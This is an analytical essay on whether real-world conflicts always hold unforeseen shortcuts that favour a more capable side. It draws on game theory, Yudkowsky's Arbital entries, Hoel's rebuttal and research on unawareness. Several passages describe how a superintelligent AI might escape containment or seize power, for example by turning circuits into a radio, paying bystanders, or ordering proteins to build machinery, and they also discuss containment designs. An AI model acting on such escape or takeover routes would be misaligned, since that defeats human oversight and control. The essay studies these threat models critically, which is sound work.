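# Do real-world conflicts always offer unforeseen shortcuts, and does that favour the more intelligent side?

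## What separates a formal game from an open setting

In a formal game, such as chess or noughts and crosses, the rules settle before play begins who the players are, which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Most real conflicts are open settings, which have no such rulebook. Nobody has a complete list of what a rival company, an army or a burglar might do. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that an open setting always contains shortcuts to victory that nobody has listed, and that a capable enough planner would find one and beat humans even from a weak position. Others think that resources, access and time decide most conflicts, and that a clever planner will often look for a shortcut and find none.

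The same contest can be a formal game or an open setting. On paper, noughts and crosses has two players who take turns to mark a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a line wins. A child who knows the method cannot lose: she completes her own line when she can, blocks her opponent's when she must, and otherwise avoids positions in which the opponent threatens two lines at once. Even a chess grandmaster or a machine can only draw against her. But if she plays at the kitchen table against an uncle who badly wants to win, he can chatter until she forgets to block, offer her a biscuit to play in the wrong square, or add a cross while she looks out of the window. Her method covers every legal sequence of marks on the grid, but it doesn't protect her from distraction, bribery or cheating.

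Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia with a large section on AI safety, gives a more extreme example. A perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, unless it can turn some transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. *Logical game*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes "logical" chess from real-world chess. Logical chess is a formal game in the strict sense, because its universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. Real-world chess is a formal game played in an open setting, where a player can also bribe or drug the opponent or rearrange the board.

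### What the rules fix

Game theorists describe a strategic situation by naming its players, the strategies open to each, and each player's preferences over the possible outcomes, according to the encyclopaedia article *Game Theory*. They usually write the preferences as numbers called payoffs, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Where players move in turn, the description must also include what each player knows when choosing. In chess both players see the whole board. In bridge each player sees only her own cards during the bidding and doesn't know how the other 39 are divided among the other three hands. Bridge is still a formal game because everybody knows which cards are in the pack. A player may be unsure who holds the queen of spades, but she knows that no card from outside the pack can appear.

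*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same two formulas. If sₜ is the position at turn t, the player to move picks an action aₜ from a finite set of legal moves, A(sₜ), and the next position is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The rules supply both A and f, so anyone who has read them can list every available action and work out exactly what each would lead to. In a war or a negotiation, nobody can list every available action, and people's understanding of what each would lead to has gaps and errors.

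Even for chess, the formulas leave out the clock. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* reports that in the first game of the November 2026 title match in Geneva, Javokhir Sindarov claimed a draw by repetition too soon, and his opponent, D Gukesh, was given two extra minutes as a result. The game was drawn shortly afterwards anyway. One could add the clock to the formulas and get a larger formal game, but it is harder to add everything in the room that might disturb the players. Organisers of several earlier title matches put the players behind glass, away from the audience, while in Geneva a handful of spectators watched from a balcony just above the board. Organisers can write a rule against every disturbance they think of, but they cannot check that they have thought of them all.

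### Game trees and solved games

A game tree shows every way a formal game can go. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each path ends in a finished game. In noughts and crosses, the first player has nine squares to choose from, the second has eight, and so on, so there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders of play. Many games end early because someone completes a line, so the exact number is 255,168. There are far fewer positions, because different orders of play can lead to the same grid. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as one.

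Given the whole game tree, a mechanical procedure can find perfect play. It labels each finished game a win, a draw or a loss for the first player, then works back to the root one move at a time. A position takes the best label among its branches if the first player is to move, and the worst if the second player is. The root's label is the result when both sides play perfectly, which for noughts and crosses is a draw. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) traces formal game-tree search back to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913.

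*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) distinguishes three senses in which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the start is known, weakly solved when a strategy that secures this result is also known, and strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every legal position, including those that arise only after blunders. Noughts and crosses is strongly solved. Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board, is only ultra-weakly solved on large boards. The first player must have a winning strategy on a board of any size, because Hex cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, but this argument doesn't show what the strategy is.

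Allis adds that the strategy must run on reasonable resources, roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without that condition, chess would count as solved, because searching its full game tree would find the strategy. But the tree grows fast. White has 20 possible first moves, and after Black's reply there are 400 possible positions. Allis estimated the size of a full tree by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average number of turns, which gives 35⁸⁰ for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go.

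| Game | Legal moves per turn | Turns per game | Positions | Size of game tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 9, then one fewer each turn | up to 9 | 5,478 | at most 362,880 |
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | about 10⁴⁷ | about 10¹²³ |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | about 10³⁶⁰ |

For comparison, the observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Mathematicians know the exact number of legal Go positions, whereas *Sequencing Chess* (2016) estimates the number of legal chess positions at 10⁴², give or take seven powers of ten. Nobody had solved chess by December 2026, but the great majority of games between engines end in draws, which Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* takes as a sign that perfect play leads to a draw.

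A small game tree limits how skilled a player can become. Chess players differ enormously in strength, and their Elo ratings, which can be used to calculate expected scores, span a wide range. On a similar scale for noughts and crosses, a child who knows the method would already be at the top. Tree size is only a rough guide, though. In Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, the tree can be arbitrarily large, yet a short calculation is enough to play perfectly.

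### Three kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a route to a goal that the other side did not foresee and that takes far fewer resources than the routes it did foresee. An unforeseen route that takes as many resources as the others is a surprise but not a shortcut. If the other side did foresee the route, it has had time to prepare for it.

An outside-the-rules route uses actions that the game's definition doesn't include, so in the notation above they are not in A. For example, two couples are waiting for the last table in a restaurant that seats people in order of arrival, and the couple at the back bribes the head waiter. The related entry *real is rich* lists about a dozen ways to win a chess match, including bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces while he looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. Whether such actions reach the goal depends on what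 the goal is. A bribe can win the trophy, but it doesn't help a player who wants to find out whether an opening is sound.

An overlooked legal move was in A all along. *Learning to Play* gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who works out a route to the supermarket by trial and error, memorises it and never tries another. A quicker street may run one block over, open to everyone, and a neighbour who knows it will get to the last loaf of bread first. Something similar has happened on a large scale in chess. Hindustan Times recounts that in recent years, with the rules unchanged, engines found defences for Black in openings that experts had thought dubious or even unplayable. The new moves mostly gave Black equality, which is less than the word "shortcut" suggests.

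A shortcut through unknown facts relies on something the other side does not know, so that side would not recognise the plan as good even if it saw it in advance. For example, if someone puts a hard avocado in a paper bag with a ripe banana, a housemate who has never heard that ripe bananas give off ethylene, a gas that ripens other fruit, will not see that this ripens the avocado. Arbital describes people in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house. They could have followed a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house until somebody ran the machine. In such cases the opponent may know that the action is available, but he is wrong about what it will do.

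The kinds can mix. *Real is rich* lists a move that is especially likely to fool a particular opponent because of how his mind works. The move is legal, and it succeeds because of facts about the opponent that he may not know.

### Four claims inside one

"The more intelligent side will find a shortcut and win" sounds like a single claim. It contains four:

1. A shortcut exists.
2. A capable planner can find it.
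3. The planner can afford to carry it out.
4. The opponent cannot find it, block it or copy it.

Each of the four claims can hold while the next one fails. In Hex, a winning strategy certainly exists, but no one has found one for a large board. The machine in Arbital's example might think of hiring a bystander but not have the twenty thousand dollars to do it. The uncle might have plenty of biscuits, but the child might call her mother, or eat the biscuit and then block his line anyway. The argument needs all four claims, so modest doubts about each add up. If each holds nine times in ten, given the ones before it, all four hold about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But a planner with many candidate shortcuts gets many tries and needs only one to work.

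The claim that real-world conflicts always offer a shortcut is much stronger than the claim that they often do, because a single conflict without one would disprove it. To defend it, someone would have to show that no such conflict can occur, and a vast supply of possible moves is not enough to show this. Allis describes a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which the solver tries to turn the string MI into MU. The solver may add a U after a final I, double whatever follows the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. These rules can generate endless new strings, but never MU. The string starts with one I, and neither doubling the number of I's nor subtracting three from it can produce a multiple of three. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the solver can't reach it.

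Real conflicts, unlike this formal puzzle, have no closed list of rules, as a believer in shortcuts can fairly reply. But the case for shortcuts then rests entirely on this openness, which only means that nobody has the full list of actions. An action missing from everyone's list may turn out to be useless or take too many resources. Even *Real is rich* classes only "almost all" real-world problems as rich domains, and it concedes that "almost all" is imprecise. Rich domains are Yudkowsky's term for domains that are too large and irregular for us to search fully and whose known workings do not let us easily rule outcomes out.

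The difference matters for forecasts about AI. If all four claims hold nearly everywhere, an AI much more capable than humans would win from almost any starting position, and limiting its money or network access would add little safety. If any of them is regularly false, forecasters also have to consider what the system can access, how much time it has and who is monitoring it.

People who hold the rival view can accept that unforeseen routes often appear. They argue that many goals have no shortcut, that long plans in a chaotic world go wrong however clever the planner is, and that the side with more resources, better access and more time can withstand a surprise, learn from it and respond with the same tools.

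## The argument that almost every real setting has unforeseen routes

Yudkowsky made the case for unforeseen routes in a group of short entries for Arbital, from 2015 onwards. He argues that almost every real-world setting is too large and too poorly understood for people to rule out what a more capable planner could do in it. The neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel replies that many of the supposed shortcuts do not exist, so no amount of intelligence will find them.

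### Rich domains

The entry *Rich domain* gives two conditions for a domain to be rich: the people searching it can't search it fully, and they can't easily rule out outcomes. Both conditions depend on who is searching, so a domain can be rich for a child but not for an engineer.

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. A thief who can only turn the dials, and learns nothing from a wrong guess, needs about 5,000 tries on average, however clever he is. But if the owner locks her bicycle to a railing outside a café, the thief can also bring bolt cutters, watch her dial the code, try her birthday, or ask the waiter for help, claiming that the bike is his and he has forgotten the combination. She can't list every method he might use, so she can't prove that the bicycle is safe.

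*Rich domain* lists examples from narrow to rich: logical noughts and crosses, logical chess, logical Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above logical Go, although Go has vastly more positions, so a live opponent in a real room evidently matters more than the size of the game. Logical chess does not count as rich, even though nobody can search all of it, because its rules still give firm guarantees. For example, a bishop that starts on a dark square will never reach a light one, and nothing outside the board can affect the result.

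Yudkowsky thinks that only something like logical noughts and crosses is indisputably narrow, because everything in the physical world interacts with everything else. Even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. In his working notes, he concedes that probably nobody, including an AI, could make use of that pull. This matters because an influence is only a route if someone can use it to get a result they want.

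His list of ways to win a physical game of chess has more practical examples. A player can offer sweets, swap pieces, sabotage the cameras, annoy the opponent, try to make him misremember something, promise to let him win later games, drug him, shoot him or bribe the referees. A machine might turn its circuits into a radio, as in the noughts and crosses example, and build a smarter agent on the internet. The last item is to find an entirely different way to get whatever winning was meant to bring.

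The list supports the argument less than its length suggests. If Yudkowsky could list these routes, tournament organisers can too, and they already guard against several. Some would also take far more effort than practising chess. The argument depends on routes nobody has listed, and the variety of known routes is only indirect evidence that more exist.

### Plans that people cannot foresee or recognise

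Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable can depend on the domain. Arbital gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

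An agent is usually cognitively uncontainable because it is smarter than the people watching it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. But Arbital also describes agents that surprise people despite being less competent overall, because they search where people seldom look. A toddler who wants the biscuits on the worktop may discover that he can climb the open drawers, which his parents didn't foresee even though he is not cleverer than they are. So an agent can be cognitively uncontainable without being likely to win.

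In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the observer also lacks the knowledge needed to understand the solution. Yudkowsky's main example is the air conditioner. A tenth-century householder would not expect one to cool his house even if he had the exact blueprint. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which heats it. The fluid gives off that heat outdoors, then expands and turns cold, so it can absorb heat from the room. To follow this, the householder would have to know how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

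*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same example to the human mind. It argues that optical illusions, hypnosis and afterimages show how poorly people understand their own brains. Someone up against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should therefore expect to lose to a plan that he would not understand even after seeing it. Afterimages are weak support for that conclusion. Anyone who stares at a red square for half a minute will see a greenish patch on a white wall, but the patch won't make him act against his own interests.

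### The argument in numbered premises

The entries do not number their premises. Written out in full, and continued as far as victory for the more capable side, the argument runs:

1. Almost every real setting offers more possible actions than people can search, and the actions follow no simple pattern.
2. People know too little about such settings to rule out most outcomes easily.
3. A planner more capable than people considers actions that they overlook, and works out facts that they lack.
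4. So people cannot list everything the planner might do, or be confident that a given goal is beyond it.
5. At least one of the overlooked actions reaches the goal at a much lower cost than the routes people foresaw.
6. The planner finds that action and carries it out before anyone stops it.
7. So the more capable planner wins, even from a weak position.

The Arbital entries mostly argue for the first four lines, which are about what people can't foresee or rule out. The fifth line is a claim about the world, and it doesn't follow from people's ignorance. For example, people can't rule out that an attic they have never looked in holds a valuable painting, but hardly any such attics do.

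Yudkowsky asserts the later steps in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming power. His example is a system that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the results, which assemble into microscopic machinery. A specific proposal like this is the right kind of support for the fifth line, but chemists and biologists would have to judge whether it would work, since that can't be inferred from the openness of the real world.

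He is more careful about how often the claim holds. He writes "almost all", never "always", and restates this as a minimum probability. He says people should give any superintelligence at least a 1/3 chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a "provability oracle".

*Relevant limited AI* describes such an oracle. It sits in a shielded box, receives a mathematical statement and may output only a formal proof. A simple checker prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof. Only that digit reaches the outside world, so people may really know every kind of option the machine has. The entry adds that the machine is not obviously very useful.

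Yudkowsky's 1/3 is the minimum probability that an AI has options people haven't foreseen, not the chance that the AI wins. It allows up to a 2/3 chance that people have foreseen them all. Elsewhere he asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI in a sealed computer with no rich output channels. He asks whether the figure is more like 20% or 80% and leaves the question open. An answer of 80% would contradict his 1/3 minimum, unless the AI's options were as limited as the oracle's.

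### Past surprises and known limits

Yudkowsky lists considerations for and against strong uncontainability. One consideration in favour is that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and the exploits discovered in it so far have often been surprising. These cases show that people's lists of possible exploits have been incomplete before. They are weaker evidence of how often a search for exploits succeeds, because people who search and find nothing seldom write about it.

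He also appeals to history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although they were the same species, and he asks why today's generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. That's a fair question, but the strength of the comparison depends on the problem he chooses. A tenth-century parent trying to get a baby to sleep would recognise most of what parents do now. And the air conditioner took centuries of experiments by many people, whose brains were no better than their ancestors'. History is good evidence that undiscovered facts can be very useful, but much weaker evidence that one planner could discover them quickly by thinking.

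He puts well-measured domains on the other side. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely, and know why they hold, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. This limit rules out one method of getting gold, but someone who wants gold can still buy, steal or inherit it. Physicists can even make minute amounts from lead in a particle accelerator, though this costs far too much relative to the gold's value to count as a shortcut.

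Yudkowsky's other piece of counterevidence is the Fermi paradox. The universe is vast and old, yet nobody has seen signs of another civilisation. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. Yudkowsky calls this weak evidence about the most powerful possible agents. It has little bearing on everyday conflicts, such as those involving thieves or waiters.

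### Hoel's denial

Erik Hoel's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* takes its title from the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that cadets cannot win. Hoel compares the superintelligence of AI-risk arguments to Doctor Who, the television time traveller, who can always think his way out of trouble because the scriptwriters give him a way out. Even if an AI were a hundred times smarter than a person at every kind of problem people solve, Hoel denies that it could always find a winning plan. He argues that in a world with chaotic dynamics, limited data and P ≠ NP, not every problem has a vastly more efficient solution, and that when people fail to find one, it is because none exists, not because they lack intelligence.

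The dials of the bicycle lock fit Hoel's description. If a thief really has only the dials to work with, being more intelligent doesn't reduce the number of tries he needs. Hoel extends the point to strategy games with uneven starting positions and to a lone AI that sets out to conquer the world.

Hoel and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Almost every problem could have a shortcut even if, as Hoel says, not *every* problem does. Hoel also makes the stronger claim that many tasks have none. This too can be true in a world full of rich domains, because a domain is rich when people can't easily rule out a shortcut, whether or not one exists. The two disagree about whether people can know in advance that no route exists. Hoel is sure that there is no route to world conquest, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody can be sure.

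People sometimes miss a solution they are able to find because they look in the wrong place. Hoel also leaves this out, considering only that people are not clever enough or that no solution exists. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. People had overlooked the disproof even though, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it used existing mathematical tools. The article reports that the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly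 hard problems.

Hoel argues that nobody can solve a problem by intelligence alone without enough data about it, and that curing cancer, for instance, takes experiments. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* presents the opposing view. Beings in another universe send pictures to a civilisation of very clever humans by making stars flicker, one bit per second. The first picture has 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. The humans work out much of the senders' physics from a handful of these pictures and eventually take over their world.

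The mathematics behind the story is sound. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are, so twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility in about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). This is why Twenty Questions is winnable. People usually learn much less than that from what they see, and Yudkowsky accepts that data unconnected to a question cannot help to answer it. The humans in his story also have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens. The story shows that scarce data can limit a planner less than it seems to, but not that the data a planner needs will be available.

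### What P versus NP can and cannot support

Hoel writes as if P ≠ NP were established, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) explains that NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, as with a completed Sudoku. In terms close to Hoel's, Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) says that either there is a secret shortcut that nobody has discovered, or the problems truly are hard, as most researchers suspect.

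A party host, for example, has twenty yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to serve fish, play music or eat outdoors. Each guest names three wishes about different decisions and will be content if at least one comes true. The host can check a given plan against the guests' wishes in minutes. But to find a plan that pleases everyone, she may have to try up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and each further decision doubles that number. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. If P ≠ NP, no method solves every case of it efficiently.

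Even if Hoel is right about P ≠ NP, the theorem would only rule out a fast method that solves every case, including the worst ones as problems grow. Quanta Magazine describes how often hard problems are actually hard as a separate question. With twenty decisions and a dozen guests, the host will usually find a perfect plan by fixing one complaint at a time. She may also not need a perfect plan. If she tosses a coin for every decision, a guest goes home unhappy only when all three wishes fail, which has probability (½)³ = 1/8. On average, 35 out of 40 guests will then be content without any planning. For some problems even a good approximation is hard to guarantee in the worst case, but someone in a conflict usually needs only a better plan than the opponent's.

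If P = NP, on the other hand, believers in shortcuts would gain less than they might hope. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof would not necessarily supply a method fast enough to use. A method whose steps grew as the hundredth power of the number of decisions would count as efficient, but for a party with twenty decisions it could still take 20¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10¹³⁰, which is far more work than trying all million plans.

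Many real planning problems are not in NP, because nobody can check a proposed plan quickly. The tenth-century householder could not tell from the blueprint whether the air conditioner would work, and a general cannot tell whether a plan to deceive an enemy works until the enemy responds. Planning of this sort may be harder than anything in NP, so the difficulty of checking plans does not support the claim that shortcuts exist. But it does make P ≠ NP a poor summary of why real conflicts might lack shortcuts.

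Results from late 2026 give some support to each side. For about 25 years many computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which in effect states that the host's worst-case effort must grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Most of the field was confident that no shortcut around this existed. In October, AI models disproved the hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's model found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than exponentially, but still too fast to count as efficient, so P versus NP remains open. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated.

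A month later, a proof confirmed Hoel's general point in one case. Suppose thirteen guests each list the chairs they would accept, and the host wants to know how many complete seating plans are possible. The answer is called the permanent, which for a thirteen-by-thirteen grid is a sum of more than six billion products. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs changed, and it can be computed efficiently with a shortcut. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a Claude model at Anthropic proved that the permanent has no such shortcut: no method built from additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size. Greater intelligence therefore cannot find such a method. Still, mathematicians have known since 2001 how to estimate the number of seating plans efficiently, and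 a host who only wants to seat everybody needs just one plan, which a standard method finds quickly.

### Always, almost always, or often enough

Real conflicts don't always offer a shortcut, because some goals appear to be physically impossible. Suppose an uncle bets his niece that he can send a message to the nearest star and have a reply by breakfast. Light takes more than four years to get there, so he loses under any physics that people have reason to believe. A defender of "always" could answer that the uncle really wanted the five pounds, and that he can talk his niece into calling off the bet. This is like the last item on the chess list, where a player finds another way to get what winning was meant to bring. But if the goal may change whenever a route to it is closed, the claim is no longer about shortcuts to that goal.

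It is plausible that almost every real setting is rich, because people can't list every action in most of them and, outside a few well-measured sciences, can seldom prove that a goal is out of reach. Nobody has the evidence to show that almost every real setting also contains shortcuts. That would take a fair sample of conflicts in which very capable planners searched hard and somebody recorded both failures and successes. The result would also depend on how strictly the goals are defined, as the uncle's bet shows.

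The argument does support a weaker claim, that shortcuts turn up often enough that people usually can't rule one out. Past surprises are evidence for this, as is the failure of a hypothesis that specialists had trusted for a quarter of a century. Yudkowsky's figure of 1/3 also fits this claim, though it is his judgement and not a measured frequency. Exceptions occur where a known law or a short list of possible actions rules out shortcuts, as with the chemist's lead and perhaps the provability oracle.

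The weaker claim is enough for some kinds of planning. Suppose a bicycle is worth £600 and a second lock costs £20. The lock is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than one in thirty, even if the owner thinks theft is unlikely and doesn't know how a thief would do it.

*Omni Test*, another entry in the group, takes the precaution much further. It asks the designers of an advanced AI to suppose that the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do harm, the designers should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely such powers seem. The entry compares this to a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up. NASA engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century.

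In practice, safety should therefore not depend on guesses about what an AI can't know or do. Designers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. The entry instead recommends a system that pauses itself whenever it acquires an unapproved ability. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are a second line of defence. *Rich domain* adds that designers should flag every point where they rely on the AI having few options.

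This advice can be sound even if most settings contain no shortcut, because a single overlooked route may be enough for a disaster. Parents lock away bleach even if they think their toddler probably wouldn't drink it. But the advice is a poor guide to which side will probably win a conflict, because it is based on the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely a usable route is.

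## How game theory and war games treat moves nobody has listed

Game theorists can calculate what a secret move is worth, but they first need a way to describe a contest that the two sides picture differently. In the standard framework, every player knows the whole game tree, so nobody can face a move they had never thought of. Since the early 2000s, several researchers have dropped that assumption. Military planners use an older and more practical method, in which they ask someone to play the enemy and watch what that person does.

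### Uncertainty and unawareness

A railway station has two exits, and its ticket inspector can stand at only one of them. A passenger without a ticket gets away if he uses the other. The inspector is uncertain which exit he will choose, but she knows it will be one of the two, so she can give each a probability and make a plan that allows for both.

Now suppose there is also a gap in the fence behind the bicycle shed, and the inspector has never thought that anyone could leave that way. Game theorists call this unawareness, which *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. She has no opinion about how likely that route is, so she gives it no probability, not even zero. Nobody can ask her whether passengers could leave through the fence without making her aware that they might.

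In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how game theory can handle players who lack information about each other. The theorist adds a chance move at the start of the game that settles the unknown fact, such as whether a passenger has a ticket, and lets only some players see the result. But Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that such techniques still assume every player is aware of every possible move. This is often unrealistic. A dishonest company may rely on customers not knowing that they can complain, and an army may have a weapon its enemy has never heard of.

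A strategy in the standard framework is also a complete plan, with a reply to everything the opponent could do. A player may not expect the opponent's choice, but she already has a reply to it. The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected in 1972 that this removes surprise, which he considered the most powerful element in war. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes this objection and argues that games with unawareness can answer it.

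### A separate game for each player

Halpern and Rêgo model a situation as several games instead of one. The first is the game as it really is, and the others are games that players might believe they are playing. Each of these others contains only the moves the player is aware of and what she thinks the other players are aware of.

One of their examples can be told as a story about two neighbours, Anna and Ben. Anna can keep her lawnmower at home, which is worth 1 to each of them, or lend it to Ben. If she lends it, Ben can mow only his own lawn and return the mower late, which is worth 0 to Anna and 2 to him, or he can mow both lawns and stay for dinner, which is worth 2 to Anna and 3 to him. If both are aware of all these options, Anna can lend the mower and Ben will mow both lawns. But if Anna hasn't thought of the possibility that Ben might mow her lawn, she keeps the mower at home and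 both are worse off. One person's failure to foresee a move can therefore hurt both people, as well as being something the other can exploit.

Anna may also see every option but doubt that Ben does. If she thinks the probability that he hasn't thought of mowing both lawns is p, lending the mower is worth 2(1 − p) to her on average and keeping it is worth 1, so she should lend it if p is below 1/2. Her best choice therefore depends on what Ben has thought of as well as on what he wants.

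In a standard game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Halpern and Rêgo extend the idea by giving a player a separate strategy for each game she might come to believe she is playing. Each strategy must be a best reply within that game, and they prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists. In the two-exit game, the inspector's best plan is to toss a coin to decide where to stand. If she then sees the passenger squeeze through the fence, she needs a new plan for a game with three exits. She could not have prepared that plan in advance because she didn't expect to discover another exit.

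Other researchers have built similar frameworks. Yossi Feinberg describes each player by listing what she is aware of, what she is aware that the others are aware of, and so on. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use a collection of game trees, which Foo and Schipper call a forest. The largest tree contains every move, and the smaller ones leave some out. A player whose turn comes in the largest tree may believe she is in a smaller one. Economists have used this framework to study insurance contracts, political campaigns and what sellers choose to disclose.

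### Suspecting a move without knowing what it is

If the trains are full, ticket sales are low and the inspector hardly ever catches anyone, she may conclude that there is another way out, even though she doesn't know where it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, an extra branch in her subjective game that stands for something that the passenger can do but that she can't describe. She doesn't know what would follow it, so she writes down what she expects the result to be worth.

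A chess program looks a certain number of moves ahead, then estimates who is better instead of following every line to the end. Human chess players also know the rules without seeing all the consequences, and *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) allows for players who are unaware of some legal moves.

A virtual move can change what a player should do. Suppose the inspector could instead check tickets on the train, where she would catch four in ten of the passengers without one, however they planned to leave. If the station has only two exits, she should stand at one of them, because she would catch half. But if there is a probability q that a passenger without a ticket knows another way out and uses it, her chance of catching him at an exit is only (1 − q)/2. Once q is above 1/5, she should check the train, even though she doesn't know where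 the other way out is. Similarly, Halpern and Rêgo mention that a country that suspects its enemy of having an unknown weapon may offer peace, and that someone who expects to hear of new options may put off a decision.

The inspector still has to choose a value for q. Yudkowsky's minimum of 1/3 for unforeseen options is one such value. Halpern and Rêgo's method can be used to plan with such a value, but not to check whether it is right.

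### What a secret route is worth

With two exits and one inspector, the passenger gets away half the time if both play well. Either of them can guarantee an even chance by tossing a coin to choose an exit, whatever the other does, so neither can do better against a good opponent.

If he knows about the gap and she doesn't, he always gets away. Once she knows about it and can guard it, she should guard each of the three routes one time in three, and he gets away 2/3 of the time. The gap therefore adds 1/2 to his chance of escape while it is secret and 1/6 afterwards. The lasting 1/6 comes from having a third route, and the other 1/3 comes from her not knowing about it.

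| Routes out | Routes the inspector knows | Inspectors | Passenger gets away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | always |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | never |

A second inspector would cut his chance to 1/3, which is less than he had before he found the gap. In general, k guards on n equally good routes, all known to both sides, leave the attacker a chance of 1 − k/n. A defender with enough guards can make up for an extra route she knows about, but guards at the two exits can't stop someone who leaves through the fence, however many guards there are.

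The secret's total value depends on how often the two sides meet. In a single decisive contest, the passenger gets the full benefit of surprise and the inspector has no chance to respond. A commuter who travels every day may gain more from the extra 1/6 in the long run, unless the railway company hires the second inspector or mends the fence.

The secret may also last longer than one journey. When the inspector stands at the east exit and nobody appears, she will assume he left by the west one, which she expects half the time. If there were only two exits, she would miss him five times in a row with a probability of 1/32, so she may put even that down to bad luck.

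### Discovery and what stays hidden

Schipper distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds one that the player had not conceived of. The inspector learns when she notices that a certain passenger prefers the west exit, and discovers when she sees him crawl through the fence.

In Schipper's first example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, who has three ways to respond. Suppose the principal is a café owner and the agent is her assistant. She knows of only two things he might do if she left him to close up, and she would gain from either, so she delegates. He then does the third thing, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. The next day they are in a different game, because she now knows about the third option, and she closes the café herself. Schipper calls the first game "self-destroying" because sensible play in it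 changes a player's picture of the game, and the second "self-confirming" because nothing that happens in it surprises anyone.

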